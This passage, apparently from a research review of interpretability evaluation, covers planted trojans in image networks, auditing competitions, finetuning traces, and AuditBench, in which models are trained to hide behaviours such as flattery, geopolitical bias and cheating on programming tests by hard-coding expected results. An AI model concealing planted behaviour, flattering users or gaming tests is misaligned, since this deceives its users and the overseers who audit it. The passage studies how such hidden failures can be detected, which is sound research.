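must be below 0.5, even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, so the result failed.

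The deliberately wrong interpretation in step 6 has the same purpose. People who design attacks tend to choose large, striking objects and place them effectively, whatever they believe about the network. Attacks designed with equal care from a wrong interpretation control for this skill, which random photographs do not. If the claim about coloured circles leads to 150 successes in 250 attempts and the claim about green leaves leads to 100, R is 0.67, and most of the success doesn't depend on coloured circles. Ideally, the designers would not know which claim is the real one.

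Other sciences use similar checks. Economists who study a new law look for its supposed effect in the years before the law existed, because an effect that appears then must have another cause. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, applies this reasoning to algorithms that help make decisions such as whom a university should admit. Such an algorithm should predict the intended outcome better than it predicts an applicant's gender or race. In Coston's admissions example, the test established this for gender but not for race. Coston treats the race result as inconclusive, and Eftekharizadeh similarly concludes only "not established" when an interpretation fails its control.

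### Planting failures to find

Researchers can test their methods more directly by planting a failure themselves, because they then know what the methods should find. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 by altering some of its training images, typically one in every 3,000.

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
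|---|---|---|
| Patch | a smiley emoji anywhere in the picture leads to "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style | a piggy bank redrawn in the style of jellybeans leads to "ruler" | 82% to 100% |
| Natural object | a fork in the photograph leads to "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

They then applied nine methods that generate or select pictures likely to cause a chosen wrong answer. Each method produced ten pictures per trojan, and 100 people looked at them and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

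The best single method averaged 49%, which became the record for later researchers to beat. If people either recognise the trigger or guess blindly, that score means they recognised it about 42% of the time. Three of the four best methods were feature-level adversaries or built on them, including SNAFUE, and the fourth was a version of feature visualisation applied to the target label. Visualising individual neurons inside the network helped less than visualising the label, and no method helped people find the style triggers. Casper and colleagues also tried 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a trigger, and most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector.

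The benchmark meets several of the demands above, since it fixed the right answers and the number of attempts and includes the failures in its results. But it has no control group that guessed without seeing the pictures, so it compares people with chance instead of with their own unaided guesses. Picking a trigger from a list is also easier than naming it unprompted.

### The 2024 competition

A competition at the machine-learning conference SaTML built on this benchmark. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one team set a new record with an improved generator of feature-level adversaries, but style triggers remained hard to find.

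A second contest came closer to the failure-building test because entrants had no list of options to choose from. The organisers planted four more trojans and revealed only the wrong label each produced. The rules, set out in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, allowed entrants only one guess per trojan.

| Method | "Lawn mower" (spoon) | "Drum" (carrot) | "Coho salmon" (chair) | "Punching bag" (potted plant) |
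|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

The column headings give each wrong label, with its trigger in brackets. These guesses are impressive because a person would be unlikely to connect a carrot with a drum without studying the network.

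SNAFUE's wrong guesses may have reflected real associations that the network had learned from ordinary photographs, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves often appear with punching bags. Pasting boxing gloves into an image might well have produced the label "punching bag", but the contest would still have counted the guess as a miss because the organisers had not planted that association.

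### Why planted failures may be easier

Planted failures, or trojans, are a good test of whether a method can find a specific, unexpected link between an input and an answer. Casper told Filan that a deceptive AI system would have similar triggers for its bad behaviour. But there are several reasons to doubt that a method that finds trojans will find natural failures equally well.

Planting a trojan usually creates a strong association between its trigger and the network's output, so Casper and colleagues warn that finding trojans may be much easier than ordinary debugging. They also chose triggers that most people would recognise, while many natural failures seem to depend on patterns that nobody can name.

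Planting a failure also lets researchers compare the network with one that lacks the failure. The two methods that found all four secret trojans both used such comparisons. TextCAVs ranked concepts by how much more they affected the trojaned network than an ordinary ImageNet network, and RFLA-Gen2 used differences between trojaned and clean networks. Someone looking for a natural weakness can't make this comparison, because they have no copy of the network without the weakness.

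Planting a failure in a language model can leave traces that have little to do with the failure itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had trained further on a narrow topic, such as false facts about baking cakes. They gave the original and retrained models the same unrelated web text and computed the difference between their activations. Even on the first few words, the difference pointed to terms such as "culinary". A program that could use this information identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than programs that could only talk to the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, but in some cases the model learned the planted behaviour less well.

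In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) show how much the method of planting a behaviour in a model matters. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. Each behaviour appears in four models trained in different ways, for a total of 56 models. An investigating program questions each model and then makes ten guesses about what is wrong with it, and a language model judges whether any guess is right.

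With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having the model continue many automatically written fragments of text, without looking inside the model. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A benchmark with only the easiest group would have made several tools look much more useful than they are.

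Tools that examine activations helped in some cases. One model was biased against the regulation of AI, and the investigator found this bias in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But this model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, and the investigator found the bias in 15 of 16 runs with a tool that doesn't use activations. In another model, the autoencoder showed features related to programming contests, but the investigator still failed to work out that the model was cheating on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code.

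Researchers can also score explanations on natural failures. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters. ARC treats an explanation of a network as a way to calculate its average error from its mechanism. It compares the accuracy of this calculation with the accuracy of an estimate made by running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. The random runs show how well someone could do without the explanation. But this method scores only how much a network fails, so two explanations could predict the same average error while disagreeing about which inputs cause it.

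### The MNIST labelling puzzle

Researchers can also plant a whole rule in a network. In 2023 Casper invented a rule that sorts the MNIST images of handwritten digits into two classes, trained a small network on it, and challenged others to recover the rule from the network. Casper later reviewed the results in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* and explained that the aim was to set a problem that solvers had not chosen to suit their own methods.

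Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, found that 48 of the 200 neurons in one layer detected a particular handwritten 1, 31 detected its photographic negative, and the other 121 did nothing useful. The network put an image in class 1 if either set of detectors responded strongly, and in class 0 otherwise. A formula based on this account agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

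The account also predicts the effect of disabling one group of detectors. On images that resembled the negative, disabling the detectors for the negative reduced performance to chance, while disabling the detectors for the 1 made almost no difference. On images that resembled the 1, the effects were reversed.

An earlier version of this experiment failed. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn set the detectors for the negative to zero, the network put almost every image in class 1. They found that these detectors push the answer towards class 0 when they detect nothing, so setting them to zero removed this push. They set each neuron to its lowest observed activation instead. Under Eftekharizadeh's rules, this is a reasonable change during development, but the revised experiment should use new images. The two researchers did at least describe and explain the failed version.

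In another test, they replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on a different image that, according to their account, should have the same effect. 93% to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

Casper's actual rule used the distance from one image, which is the sum of the differences between corresponding pixels. Images at a small or large distance belonged to class 1, and those in between to class 0. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's formula looks different because it multiplies pixels, but it is nearly equivalent. If x is a pixel of the image, between 0 and 1, and the matching pixel t of the target is either 0 or 1, then

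|x − t| = t − 2x(t − ½).

Summed over all pixels, the left side is the distance. On the right side, the sum of t is the same for every image, and the rest is −2 times the similarity that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn calculated. The two sides would match exactly if every pixel of the target were pure black or white, and most MNIST pixels are close to one or the other.

Casper published the target image as a hint and later regretted it, because one person used it to find the rule by playing with the network, without studying its internals. Stating the correct rule therefore doesn't by itself show that someone has understood the network. The evidence for Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's account comes from their experiments on the neurons.

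Pearce and colleagues later recovered the same rule from weights alone. Their method doesn't work on Casper's original network, so they trained a new one with a bilinear layer. They found one large positive eigenvalue λ, whose eigenvector v resembled the target, and a negative constant, −b. In simplified form, the score for class 1 minus the score for class 0 is

λ(v·x)² − b.

This is positive when v·x is above √(b/λ) or below −√(b/λ), that is, when the image strongly matches either the pattern or its negative. The calculation did not require the images or the hint. But the solution was already public, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a known rule, which is a weaker result than showing that it would have led someone to an unknown one.

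Neither team reports using the rule to predict the network's mistakes. Researchers could do so now that the rule is public, because any answer that differs from it is a mistake. If the network calculates roughly the right similarity but has slightly wrong cut-offs, its mistakes should lie close to the two cut-offs. To test this, researchers could make new images on both sides of each cut-off, and others far from both as controls.

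In Casper's second puzzle, a transformer sorts pairs of numbers into two classes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained much of how it works, but argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from the network. Casper accepted this as a solution with reservations, and noted that it doesn't explain the network's mistakes. These mistakes seem to occur only where the boundary between the two classes is curved.
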